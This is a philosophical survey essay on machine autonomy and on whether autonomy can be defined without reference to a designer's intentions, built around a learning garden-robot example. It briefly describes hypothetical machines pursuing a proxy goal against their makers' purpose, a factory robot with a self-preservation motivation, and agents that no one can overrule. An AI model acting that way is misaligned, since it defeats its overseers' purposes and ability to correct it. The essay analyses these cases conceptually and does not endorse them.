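# Machine autonomy and the designer's intention

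## What "autonomy" and "the designer's intention" can mean

Machine autonomy is the capacity of a machine to act, or in a stronger sense to govern itself, without direction from people. Engineers use the word "autonomy" for cars, weapons, robots and programs that do a job unattended, while philosophers mostly reserve it for beings that decide for themselves what to live by. Writers disagree about whether one can say what a machine's autonomy is without referring to its makers' intentions. Some of this disagreement is about machines, but much of it arises because "autonomy" and "the designer's intention" each have several meanings.

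### A word for states, then for persons

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). It began as a political term. Gransche explains in *Normgiving Technology?* that a state had autonomy when it made its own laws, free from foreign rule and domestic tyranny. In 1785 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant applied the word to the will of a rational being. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he defined autonomy as "the property of the will through which it is a law to itself".

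Kant calls the opposite of autonomy heteronomy, in which the will takes its law from something it wants. In his example of lying, someone who tells the truth to keep a good name follows a conditional rule, which lapses once the good name stops mattering. Only an unconditional rule can be a law the will gives itself, such as the rule followed by someone who would tell the truth even if lying brought no disgrace.

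On this view, giving oneself the law does not mean choosing whichever law one likes. Schaab, in *Kant on Autonomy of the Will*, points to a distinction between making a law binding and determining what it requires. Kant seems to have held that nobody determines what the moral law requires, and that reason alone supplies its content. His interpreters still disagree about whether the agent even makes the law binding. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, make a similar point against computer scientists who equate autonomy with independence. They imagine a child who answers "5" to "What is 2 + 2?" and defends the answer as his autonomous choice. The child has shown independence from his teacher, but an autonomous choice needs a rational basis, which his answer lacks.

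Kant did not limit heteronomy to subjection to other people. He wrote that when inclination sets the rule, nature is really giving the law, and he also classed theories that derive duty from God's will as heteronomous. A maker's wishes would be one possible outside source of law among several, and his definition does not mention a maker.

Recent writers on machines mostly use a looser notion of autonomy. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig takes the philosophical notion to be the capacity to decide by oneself on one's goal or principle of action, and calls this "full autonomy". His example is an agent that decides by itself to pursue knowledge or justice. The agent need not have invented the principle it adopts. As Gransche notes, people find many of their norms in tradition and society, and they are autonomous in that they can accept some as binding and reject others. It seems, then, that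 a machine that gets its first values from engineers could also be autonomous, although Gransche thinks no existing machine comes close.

### What engineers mean

Engineers ask only for operational autonomy, which is the capacity to carry out a task without continuous human direction. An assembly-line robot needs little of it, because people have prepared its surroundings so that it meets few surprises. A self-driving car, Totschnig's example, needs more, because it has to respond correctly to traffic that nobody arranged in advance. But people still set its general instruction, which is to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another. A fully autonomous car would also have some control over that instruction. In Gransche's illustration, it would have to be able to refuse a trip to Munich and rev its engine instead because the vibration is pleasant, and he adds that such a car would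 no longer be useful.

Bächle's *The age of machine autonomy?* describes how the technical disciplines distinguish autonomy from automation. An automated system follows rules that people have worked out in detail beforehand, while an autonomous one finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to situations that nobody thought through step by step. The paper also reports a distinction between self-sufficiency, a thing's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A space probe that charges its batteries from its own solar panels but waits for radio commands before every manoeuvre is highly self-sufficient but has almost no self-directedness.

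In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) define an autonomous system as a machine-based system that, once activated and if properly functioning, can identify and pursue processes "without contemporaneous human input". Those processes must further a goal, task or mission "set by a human deployer", so the broader goal comes from a human by definition. The definition includes "if properly functioning" so that a system with a temporary fault still counts as autonomous and stays subject to any law that governs autonomous systems. Lundgren and Wood judge proper functioning by the system's design and intended function, not by what it can do on a given day, so even this engineering definition relies partly on the designer's intention.

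Calling something operationally autonomous also has different implications from calling it fully autonomous. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, call the technical use of "autonomy" descriptive and the human use normative. Calling a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous describes what it can do, while calling a person autonomous usually implies something about how others ought to treat that person. Kant grounded human dignity in autonomy.

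Some awkward cases fall between the car and the seeker of justice. Funk and Coeckelbergh describe a social robot whose user keeps forgetting his door key. The robot adds this to its profile of the user and, without being asked, starts games that exercise his memory. In a sense it has found its own aim, but that aim serves a larger one, helping the user, which the robot cannot change. A machine's final goal is the one it pursues as an end in itself and uses to judge its other goals. If its makers fixed that goal, the machine's autonomy is operational, however many subordinate goals it sets.

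In *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, Chiodo (2021) recalls Kant's comparison of this kind of self-movement to a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that keeps moving by itself once somebody has wound it up. Kant wrote in a later book that if people were free only in the sense that their own ideas drove them, their freedom would be no better than a turnspit's.

### The designer's intention

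Suppose a small company builds a robot to keep a garden alive while the owners are abroad. The robot has wheels, a water tank, soil probes and a camera. The engineers write a reward function instead of a watering timetable. A reward function is the rule that scores a learning system's behaviour during training. This one gives the robot points for green leaf in the camera's picture and takes away points for the water it uses. Over a summer the robot learns when and where to water. By September it waters the south bed before sunrise and the ferns along the wall every third day.

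"What the designers intended" could mean any of four things here. The first is the *particular acts* that the designers foresaw. The engineers may have pictured the robot going round the beds each evening, but they certainly did not picture the ferns and their three-day cycle. They could hardly have done so, because nobody knew in advance what each bed would need, which was why they built a machine that learns.

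They could also mean the robot's *purpose*, which is to keep the garden alive. This purpose belongs to the people, not the machine. Even a watering can has a purpose, though it has no goals. Makers and users may have different purposes for the same object, and Lundgren and Wood warn against classifying an object by its purpose in a single deployment. They argue that if an insurgent uses an autonomous car as a battering ram against the gates of a military base, it is more natural to say that he is using a car as a weapon than that the car has become a weapon.

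Then there is the *goal or values built in*, meaning what the makers wanted the robot itself to steer by. The company chose green leaf for little water as a stand-in for a living garden, and the stand-in can come apart from the purpose. Bindweed is green. A robot that waters the bindweed while it smothers the roses does well by the goal the engineers gave it and badly by the purpose they gave it for. (What a trained robot ends up steering by may be different again, because training rewards behaviour and does not write a goal directly into the machine.)

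Last, the makers may have *intended that the machine govern itself*. Suppose the company wanted a robot that would work out on its own what is worth growing, and would give up the roses if it came to favour moss. A robot that takes up moss then does exactly what the company hoped, even though it departs from every act the company foresaw and from the purpose the owners paid for. A robot that sits by the shed and waits for orders departs from this intention. Anyone who holds that autonomy requires a departure from the designer's intention therefore has to say which intention they mean.

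"The designer", in the singular, is also a simplification. It fits the garden robot fairly well, but it fits a large company's trained model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, much less well. Some employees select the training text, which many other people wrote for their own reasons. Others design the scoring or rate the model's answers against each other. Managers decide what the product is for, and the businesses that buy it add instructions. These people may want different things. Nobody wrote the model's individual dispositions, such as a habit of apologising, the way a programmer writes a line of code. The training process adjusted an enormous number of numerical settings until the behaviour scored well, and this produced the habit. For many such dispositions, nobody had an intention that the model could follow or violate. "Unintended" can mean that nobody intended a behaviour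 or, more strongly, that somebody intended the opposite.

### Independent in which way?

The phrase "independent of the designer's intention" has three readings, and arguments about machine autonomy often slide from one to another.

*Conceptual independence* means that one can define autonomy without mentioning a designer. It concerns only the definition, not where a particular machine's behaviour comes from. A robot's weight, for example, can be defined without mentioning the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer's choices determine how much the robot weighs. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler gives an example from the biologist Francisco Varela. In Varela's theory, a self-organising system is autonomous if it is a network of interdependent processes whose recurrent activity produces and maintains the boundary that makes the network a single unit, and also defines the ways in which outside events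 can disturb the system while it remains viable. This definition doesn't mention a designer, whereas the one Lundgren and Wood propose includes a human deployer.

*Causal independence* means that the designer's intention did not cause the behaviour. *Mismatch* means that the behaviour is not what the designer intended. The garden robot example can be set up so that any one of the three readings applies without the other two.

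Defining a machine as autonomous as long as nobody directs it illustrates conceptual independence alone, since the definition doesn't mention a designer. Suppose engineers want the south bed watered before sunrise and program a robot to do it. If the robot does so all week with nobody at the controls, it is autonomous by this definition, even though the engineers' intention caused its behaviour and the behaviour matches that intention perfectly.

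A definition that does name the designer might call a machine autonomous to the extent that its behaviour does not come from the designer's intention. Suppose the engineers again want the south bed watered before sunrise, but forget to install the instruction. A fault in the pump happens to open the valve over that bed at that hour every morning. The behaviour matches the engineers' intention but is causally independent of it.

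Suppose autonomy is defined by mismatch alone, so that a machine is autonomous to the extent that its behaviour departs from what the designer intended. This definition again includes the designer in the concept. The company wants to save water and raises the penalty for using it. The robot learns to water nothing, and the garden dies. Nobody intended this, but the company's intention to save water caused it by way of the higher penalty.

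A defender of the causal reading has to say which links between the designer's intention and the machine's behaviour count against the machine's autonomy, and why. Everything the robot does can be traced partly to the company's decision to build a robot, just as everything a person does can be traced partly to their parents' meeting. If any causal link were enough to cancel autonomy, no machine or human being would have it. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, remarks that people can control their own actions without controlling every force that acts on them, just as a good footballer cannot control the wind but may still use it to score from a free kick.

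The question is whether one can say what makes a machine autonomous, operationally or fully, without referring to what its makers meant it to do, be for, aim at or be like. The independence account does refer to this, because it holds that a machine is autonomous to the extent that its behaviour or goals do not come from its designer's intentions. Russell and Norvig, in a standard textbook that Hooker and Kim quote, require an autonomous agent to learn to make up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge. Other accounts base autonomy on self-modification, in which a system changes the mechanisms that produce its own behaviour, or on self-maintenance, in which it maintains the conditions of its own existence. The relational account treats autonomy as a relation between a machine and particular others in particular matters. Sceptics reply that a machine has only derived agency, which comes from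 whoever made it or uses it for a purpose, and that any account of what it does must include those people.

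## Autonomy as independence from the designer's intentions

No author seems to state the independence account in its general form. It is a reconstruction based mostly on two definitions that computer scientists published in 1995, one about a machine's knowledge and the other about its goals.

### What the machine found out for itself

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) explain autonomy with a clock whose owner is going to fly from California to Australia. If the manufacturer knew the date of the trip and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment, the clock would behave perfectly, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". They note that this is stronger than the usual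 sense of the word, in which a vehicle is autonomous if no human is directly controlling it. In a later edition of the chapter, they write that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it "relies on the prior knowledge of its designer rather than on its own percepts", where percepts are whatever its sensors take in.

In the extreme case, an agent's program only looks up actions in a table that lists one for every possible series of percepts. Russell and Norvig think such an agent has no autonomy, however well it performs, because the calculation of the best actions is entirely built in. Such a table would be impossible to build for chess, since it would need about 35 to the power of 100 entries. They recommend giving an agent some initial knowledge as well as the ability to learn, because an agent with no built-in knowledge could only act at random at first. They compare this initial knowledge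 to the reflexes that keep a young animal alive until it has learned to look after itself. With enough experience, an agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of its initial knowledge.

Suppose the engineers of the garden robot had known what every bed would need and had written it into a table. Their robot would water the ferns every third day, just as the learning robot does by September. On this definition, the robot with the table would have no autonomy, while the learning robot has some because it found out about the ferns from the garden.

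Strictly speaking, the definition removes the designer's knowledge, but this also removes her intentions about particular acts. An engineer can know that ferns do badly in dry soil without intending anything by it, but once she writes this into the robot as a watering rule, she intends the robot to act on it. The definition leaves the goal in place. Russell and Norvig judge an agent by a performance measure, a standard of success that someone outside the agent sets, usually the designer. The garden robot could learn everything it knows about gardens and still be unable to decide whether green leaves are worth having. This is therefore a demanding kind of operational autonomy, but it falls well short of full autonomy.

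### Goals of the machine's own

In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) sort everything into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object has features and can act, though "acting" here includes a cup holding coffee. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, which may be someone else's. A cup is an agent while it stores coffee for its owner, and it becomes a mere object again when it no longer serves anyone's purpose. An autonomous agent also has *motivations*, which are desires or preferences from which it generates goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. In their formal notation, an autonomous agent is an agent whose set of motivations is not empty.

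Luck and d'Inverno introduce motivations to stop a regress. If every agent took its goals from another agent, nothing would explain where any goal began, so some agents must generate their own. One of their examples is a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Normally it sets itself the goal of fitting tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it may drop that goal and go to recharge, and when it is about to overheat, it can decide to pause. They count such a robot as autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it.

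But "achievement" in this example means fixing tyres onto cars on a production line. The factory's engineers presumably chose that, as they chose to make the robot care about its power supply. Luck and d'Inverno call motivations "non-derivative", meaning that the agent does not derive them from its other goals, but they can still come from somebody else. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe write in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* that one can think of an agent as having a fixed range of motivations and regard these as innate. An engineer will usually have supplied a robot's innate motivations.

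The definition therefore rules out goals that people assign to a machine one at a time, but it allows them to set the values from which the machine derives its goals. A garden robot motivated to keep plants green and save water could decide for itself to refill its tank, or to leave the roses and tend the ferns. The company would still have chosen those motivations. Neither definition depends on what people want the robot for or on whether the company wants it to govern itself.

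Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe also warn against confusing autonomy with independence, but by independence they mean not needing other agents' help. They argue that an agent that needs help to reach its goal is still autonomous as long as the goal is its own. A defender of the independence account can agree, since a robot that needs somebody to refill its tank may still decide for itself what to water.

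### Putting the account together

The general account combines the two definitions to cover both behaviour and goals. It needs a reading of "come from" that excludes the bare decision to build the machine. On the most promising reading, an intention *settles* something about a machine when it is so because the designer meant it to be. The garden robot seeks green leaf because the engineers wanted it to, so their intentions settle that goal. Their intentions do not settle the three-day cycle of the ferns, which resulted from the state of the soil along the wall and the robot's learning. A machine is then autonomous in a given matter to the extent that its designers' intentions leave the matter unsettled.

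Some teachers of the subject come close to treating autonomy as independence from the designer's intentions. Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, state that a system isn't autonomous if its designer guides it by "a priori decisions". In *Continuum of Autonomy*, Humphrys arranges programs on a scale where autonomy rises as the human designs less. Programs written entirely by hand are at the bottom. Programs that learn from worked examples, learn from occasional rewards, or evolve under a rule for which of them survive are further up. Near the top, the human designs only the laws of physics in a simulated world, and at the very top these evolve too. Humphrys points out that moving up the scale increases both the hope of getting something nobody could have designed and the risk of getting only a simple machine after a long wait.

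A strength of this account is that it explains why a puppet is not autonomous. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, reports an intuition behind the robotics of her day, that a machine following a preconceived internal plan is "a mere puppet" even when nobody is pulling strings at the time. The weaker definition of autonomy as running unattended does not capture this intuition. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, separates independence from direct intervention, from continuous oversight and from explicit instruction. Only the third concerns the maker's intentions. A wind-up mouse has the first two once somebody lets it go, but it lacks the third because its maker settled how it would run.

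The account also allows autonomy to vary by degree, and to differ between functions of the same machine. Degrees seem to fit real programs better than Luck and d'Inverno's view that autonomy either exists or doesn't. Some prediction programs can decline to answer when a prediction would be too risky, and *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) compares two ways of building them. Such a program is as autonomous in abstaining as in predicting if it learns when to decline, but less autonomous in abstaining if a separate component that does no learning makes that decision.

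Ordinary speech also fits this view. People more readily say that a girl from a family of accountants has a mind of her own when she takes up the trombone than when she becomes an accountant.

### Worn valves and random numbers

Suppose a worn valve on the garden robot drips on the south bed all night. The engineers did not intend this, and their intentions do not determine when the water falls. The independence account seems to imply that the robot has some autonomy here. It would imply the same if a programming error sent the robot out at noon, or if a random number generator picked the next bed. But the robot does not govern itself in any of these cases.

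Both of the 1995 definitions suggest a reply, which is that a departure from the designer's intention counts only if the machine's own learning or goals produced it. Russell and Norvig require behaviour to come from the machine's experience, and a worn valve isn't experience. Luck and d'Inverno class a robot that has power but no goal as an object, not even an agent, because it could move its parts only at random. Hooker and Kim draw a similar line for people. A hiccup has causes in the stomach, but nobody hiccups for a reason, whereas a man who holds his breath to stop the hiccups is acting. The reply excludes departures caused by the valve. It also excludes those caused by random numbers, unless the robot uses the numbers to try things out and its behaviour comes from learning from the results.

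Errors in the learning itself are harder to deal with. A bug might swap colours in the camera's picture, so that dead leaf registers as green and healthy leaf as brown. The robot would then earn points for dead leaf while also saving water, and over the summer it would learn from its own experience to let every bed dry out. Porter imagines a worse case in a care home, where a robot that helps residents out of their chairs adapts its pressure and speed to each of them. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot lift much too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The robot was adapting to its user, as its makers intended, and the adaptation went wrong even though no part had worn out.

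Calling these cases malfunctions requires a standard of proper working. Lundgren and Wood take theirs from the system's design and intended function. A defender of the independence account can hardly do that, because she would be using the designer's intentions to decide which departures from those intentions count as autonomy. She would do better to use a standard that belongs to the machine. The robot with the swapped colours would be malfunctioning by its own standard if it had aims that made the swap a mistake and would correct the swap once it detected it. She then has to explain what makes an aim the robot's own, as does anyone who wants to treat the unplanned behaviour of today's trained models as autonomous. The malfunction objection doesn't refute the account, but it does show that a departure from the designer's intention is never enough on its own for autonomy.

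### Building autonomy on purpose

The company wanted its robot to decide for itself what is worth growing. Suppose the robot starts growing moss. The following argument seems to show that the company cannot have succeeded.

1. A machine is autonomous in what it does only if what it does does not come from its designer's intentions.
2. The company intended the robot to be autonomous.
3. The company succeeded: the robot is autonomous, and it is so because the company intended it.
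4. If a machine is autonomous because its designer intended it, then whatever it does in exercising that autonomy comes from the designer's intentions.
5. So the robot's choice of moss comes from the company's intentions (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So the robot is not autonomous in choosing moss (from 1 and 5), which contradicts 3.

If the argument worked, people could build autonomous machines only by accident. (Alexander Riegler's paradox of autonomy is a different one, about whether people could still interact with machines that had become autonomous.)

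Premise 4 is the doubtful one. An intention has an object, the thing it is about, and a content, what the person means to be true of that thing. The object of the company's intention is the robot, so everything the robot does is done by an intended robot. But the content is only that the robot should decide for itself what to grow, which does not include growing moss. Premise 4 moves from the object to the content, as if intending a robot meant intending each of its choices. The organiser of a raffle intends somebody to win the ham, but she need not intend any particular person to win it. In the same way, the company can intend the robot to choose something without intending it to choose any particular thing.

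*The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives the premise its best support, with a thought experiment about a car factory that runs by itself once a person has pressed a button, and whose robots can adapt to what they meet. The paper denies that the robots decide to adapt, arguing that they merely execute a program that provided for adaptation from the beginning. Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine originates nothing is similar. So is the view that the nature of artefacts depends on human minds, which *lady lovelace and autonomy of machines* (2013) describes and opposes. The garden robot's engineers did provide for adaptation, but not for this particular adaptation, which depended on how fast the soil along the wall dried out. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) grants that people design a learning system and, to varying degrees, the data it learns from, but still finds that learning brings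 relative autonomy. Only someone who thinks autonomy requires freedom from every prior constraint has to deny this.

Separating content from object removes the contradiction about moss, but the company also intended, and brought about, the fact that the robot makes choices at all. Applying the definition to that fact would produce a worse contradiction. Suppose autonomy is defined as a mismatch with the designer's intention. The company intended the robot to be autonomous, so the robot would be autonomous exactly if it was not autonomous. Distinguishing content from object does not help here, because autonomy is itself the content. The definition should therefore apply to the particular things a machine does and pursues, and not to its own autonomy. The same exception applies to humans, since no human chose to be a creature that makes choices.

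Other writers define autonomy in ways that avoid the paradox. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and defines it as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", so intended autonomy is the normal case. This is operational autonomy, which concerns the user rather than the designer. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) goes further and counts an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over it, wherever its goals came from. An agent whose builder keeps no such authority is therefore autonomous from its first step, while a car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is only "delegated". By this test, the moss robot is autonomous if the company has given up the power to overrule it. This definition escapes the paradox but abandons the independence account, because a robot that pursued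 its builder's goal for ever, to the letter, would count as autonomous as long as nobody could call it off.

One kind of case is still a problem for the distinction between content and object. Suppose two companies run the same simulation of the same robot and learn that it will choose moss. The first company doesn't mind and ships the robot. The second has always wanted a moss garden and ships the robot *because* it will choose moss. For the second company, moss is part of the content. On the independence account, the second company's robot therefore lacks autonomy in the choice and the first company's robot has it, even though the robots are exactly alike.

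### Two identical robots

The difference is clearer if one of the robots has no designer. Suppose a company builds a garden robot to plan, and elsewhere lightning strikes a scrapyard and by chance fuses the parts into a robot with the same circuits and numerical settings. The two would behave identically in the same garden. Both would seek green leaf, but only the planned robot would do so because engineers wanted it to, so the independence account makes the accidental robot the more autonomous of the two. Even more oddly, the account implies that a lookup table made in a factory has no autonomy, while the same table made by lightning would be completely autonomous because it would owe nothing to any designer's intention.

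A defender might accept that the robots differ in autonomy and argue that their histories explain the difference. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a genuine note, but it is still a forgery. The philosopher Alfred Mele puts a historical condition on human autonomy, so that it matters how a person came by her values. It is therefore not absurd for physical duplicates to differ in autonomy. But the defender also has to say what is *good* about the accidental robot's history. A bank issued the genuine note and not the forgery, but nothing comparable favors the accidental robot, which had no more say in its own settings than the planned robot did.

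I find a better reply in Russell and Norvig's examples, where there is often no designer.

 

Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away en route, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. The beetle's built-in assumption came from evolution, which has no intentions, yet they use the beetle to show what a truly autonomous agent should not be like. Their example depends on how much of the behaviour was there at the start and how much the creature learned, regardless of where the starting point came from. On this reading, two robots that start with the same settings are equally autonomous, and a lookup table has no autonomy, whether it was made by lightning or in a factory. The reply works, but it removes the designer from the definition of autonomy.

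A robot's history still matters under Russell and Norvig's test, though. Suppose the lightning produces a duplicate of the garden robot as it is in September, including the three-day cycle. The company's robot learned that cycle over a summer, while the duplicate has never seen a fern. By Russell and Norvig's test, the company's robot is more autonomous with regard to ferns, which is the opposite of what the independence account implies. The gap would probably close after another summer in the garden, as new experience replaced the initial settings in both machines.

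Anyone who wants identical machines to count as equally autonomous from the first moment can define autonomy by what a machine is able to do. *A Conceptual Characterization of Autonomy in the Philosophy of Robotics* uses branching courses of action and the logic of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if things were different, to distinguish the autonomy of a robotic arm from that of a rover on another planet. Two identical robots in identical surroundings would presumably have the same courses of action open to them, whatever their origins.

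### Free from the company, governed by what?

Suppose the company goes bankrupt and damp damages the robot's memory until its only remaining tendency is to roll towards the brightest patch in view. Nobody intended this behaviour, so the robot is independent of its designers, but sunlight determines where it goes. Boden recalls the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's description of an ant whose winding path is just a series of simple reactions to the ground in front of it. The ant prompts the intuition that a creature loses autonomy when its surroundings determine what it does. Kant would have found heteronomy in both the puppet and the ant, but the independence account explains only the intuition about the puppet.

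Hooker and Kim make this complaint against computer scientists in general, and they quote Luck and d'Inverno among others. They warn that a care robot free to choose its own means might put its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. They require an autonomous action to have two explanations, one in terms of circuits or nerves and one in terms of the agent's reasons, and the reasons must be coherent enough to explain the action. They try to derive ethics from this requirement. They argue that someone who lies because it is convenient must accept that everyone with the same reason would lie, but then nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer be convenient. They conclude that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. That conclusion is much more disputable than the requirement, since a liar may coherently expect most other people to go on telling the truth. The requirement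 does not depend on the conclusion, and the robot that follows the light fails the requirement because something causes it to roll east in the morning but it has no reason to do so.

The best defense of the independence account is that a negative definition can be legitimate. A country is independent when no foreign power rules it, whether it is a monarchy or a republic. Perhaps the account likewise describes one part of autonomy, the absence of an outside ruler. That seems right, but autonomy also requires self-government, and the damp robot is more like a stretch of land that nobody governs than a self-governing country.

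Luck and d'Inverno do offer motivations as something that could govern a machine. On the independence account, it then matters where those motivations came from. If they came from the designer, the machine isn't independent. If they came from chance, it is no more autonomous than the random number generator, and if its surroundings imposed them, the problem is the same as with the ant. If the machine derived them from earlier motivations, the same question arises about those, and so on back to the motivations it began with. No machine or person could pass a test that required independence at every stage.

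### What a repaired version would have to add

The account therefore needs to give the machine aims, rather than more independence. These aims must govern what the machine does and let it recognise some of its own behaviour as a mistake. The machine also needs some power over what it started with. Boden includes this power among her dimensions of autonomy, as the extent to which a creature can reflect on or selectively modify the inner mechanisms that direct it. Russell and Norvig's learning agent has this power over its knowledge of the world but not over its performance measure.

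Under a repaired definition, a machine might be called autonomous in a given matter to the extent that its own aims, rather than its designers' intentions, determine what it does, and that it can revise those aims in response to what it learns. The garden robot in September is fairly autonomous about where and when to water, because it can revise its subordinate goals there, but it has little autonomy about whether green leaf is worth having, because it cannot revise that aim. The robot that took up moss has considerable autonomy in both matters, provided that it could also give moss up.

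In nearly all of these cases the clause about the designers makes no difference. If the robot cannot revise its pursuit of green leaf, it is not fully autonomous, whether engineers or lightning put the pursuit there. If it can revise the pursuit, the fact that engineers put it there does not settle whether the robot is autonomous. The exception is the company that ran the simulation, saw that the robot would freely arrive at moss, and built it for that reason. Someone who thinks this company made its robot less autonomous than its twin from the indifferent company has a reason to keep the clause. Otherwise, the definition can omit the designers.

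## The view that a machine's agency is always its designer's

Sceptics about machine agency think that a machine can never do anything on its own account. If they are right, omitting the designers would be a mistake. The sceptics' best-known forerunner is the English mathematician Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

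Taken literally, the second remark doesn't rule out the engine doing other things too. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, restated the objection in 1950 as the claim that a machine can *only* do what people tell it to do, and later versions have kept the "only". But an order need not specify the act. In another of the notes, Lovelace explained that people could order the engine to replace one process with another if a specified contingency occurred. The garden robot's engineers could not have ordered the three-day cycle for the ferns, but they knew how to order the robot to find out what earned points. A sceptic can therefore admit that learning machines surprise their makers and still insist that everything the machines do carries out an order.

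### Ted and his robot

Philosophers express this view by distinguishing original agency, which does not depend on another agent's purposes, from derived agency, which a thing has only because another agent made it or uses it for a purpose. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's notes *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* introduce the distinction with an android imagined by the philosopher Susan Wolf. It passes for a human being, but a programmer controls its thoughts and movements from moment to moment. Wolf concludes that it would be irrational to resent the android or feel grateful to it. According to the notes, however, such an android is really a remotely operated vehicle, like a submersible whose cameras feed the operator's goggles, so shouting at it makes sense because it amounts to shouting at the operator.

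The case is less clear once the programmer has walked away. In the notes' next example, a paranoid survivalist called Ted rigs up strings and pulleys so that a gun fires at anyone who opens the door of his shack. He then builds R2D3, a wheeled robot with three automatic guns that shoots anyone whose face is not in its database of friends. R2D3 also learns, adding a person to the database when Ted opens the door and speaks to them in a normal tone, and so it comes to spare the postman. One day the postman is ill and R2D3 kills his substitute, without any malfunction. According to the notes, R2D3 belongs on the scrap heap and Ted in a secure psychiatric hospital, just as if the strings and pulleys had killed the man.

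1. Necessarily, an agent has original agency.
2. Necessarily, if somebody designed and programmed a thing, it has only derived agency.
3. Necessarily, a thing with only derived agency does not have original agency.
4. Every machine must have a designer and a programmer.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which the notes defend against three replies. If one machine designed another, the second machine's agency is derived at two or more removes. If a machine's program developed through reward and punishment, or through directed evolution, its agency derives from whoever gave the rewards or directed the evolution. If the machine does something surprisingly sensible, the praise goes to the designer.

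Ted's case gives this premise less support than it seems to. Suppose lightning had fused R2D3 together in a scrapyard, including its friends database, and it had then killed a postman. Nobody would want to send it to a psychiatric hospital then either. People would scrap it for the same reason as before, that it is dangerous and cannot understand what it has done. R2D3 would be equally blameless without Ted, so his role as designer explains why he is to blame but not why R2D3 isn't.

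### Baker's argument from the first person

A stronger argument would name an ability that agency requires and that no machine could have. Baker (1981) proposes one in *Why Computers Can't Act*. She argues that an agent must be able to form intentions, that forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and that machines lack this perspective.

Baker treats the first premise as a definition. She supports the second with an analysis by the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who took intending to be a disposition to think and endorse thoughts such as "I shall do A". If Jones intends to go home, his thought has to connect going home with himself *as* himself, not just with a person who, unknown to him, is Jones.

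Baker illustrates the difference with a New York millionaire whom kidnappers hit on the head and leave by a road in Vermont. He loses his memory, scrapes a living on a sheep farm and reads in the newspapers about a missing millionaire, not realizing that he is that man. He believes that the missing man is rich, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the state lottery, just as the papers report that the missing man's business has collapsed. Now he believes that he is rich and that the missing man is poor. Since he can hold either belief without the other, a first-person belief is not a belief about a person with a certain name or description, which is what Baker means by calling it "irreducible".

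She begins her case for the third premise by arguing that a program works by rules and that no rule leads from third-person information to a first-person thought. Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was the killer of Laius.

The example shows that no amount of third-person information obliges anyone to draw the first-person conclusion, but some mechanism might still produce first-person thoughts. On Baker's own account, people do not first arrive at such thoughts by inference, so something else must produce them. Perhaps a machine could have that too.

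Baker considers whether better hardware might one day give a computer a first-person perspective, and she answers by examining how computers use the word "I". Printing the word doesn't show that a program is self-conscious, because a label on a bottle of poison can also use the first person, as in "Don't drink me". This part of her case applies just as well to a chatbot, whose fluent use of "I" comes from text that people wrote. She adds that a self-conscious speaker cannot be wrong about whom she means by "I". Someone who complains of heartburn may be having a heart attack, but it could not turn out to be Ralph's heart attack. A computer, by contrast, might describe itself correctly in the third person and yet answer every first-person question as if it were a different computer. Baker concludes that the computer's "I" is only a name, which can refer to the wrong thing.

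But the confused computer's answers can also be read as false statements about itself. A man who thinks he is Napoleon and says "I lost at Waterloo" is still referring to himself, even though what he says is false.

### Where the designer comes in

None of Baker's three premises mentions a designer. Design enters when Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, spells out her reasons in full. Baker says that computers *can't* act, not just that they don't, so Berkich strengthens her third premise to the claim that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective. He then traces that perspective back to self-consciousness, because someone who has it can recognise her thoughts as her own. Three further steps exclude machines:

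1. Something is a machine only if somebody designed and programmed it.
2. Something that somebody designed and programmed operates only by transforming separate items of input according to rules.
3. Anything that operates only in this way lacks self-consciousness.

The third step of Baker's argument is what excludes machines, and it concerns how a thing works, not who made it. By the first step, the garden robot that lightning made in a scrapyard would not count as a machine. But its circuits transform input by the same rules as its factory-built twin's, so the third step would deny it self-consciousness too. If the argument succeeds, it applies to any mechanism of this kind, with or without a maker. It would then show that a computer has no agency of its own, but it would take a separate argument to show that the agency in what it does is the designer's.

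### Berkich's reply

Berkich argues that intentions do not require self-consciousness and that Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. He doesn't challenge the third step directly. He thinks it would be daft, at present, for anyone who builds robots to credit one with conscious experience.

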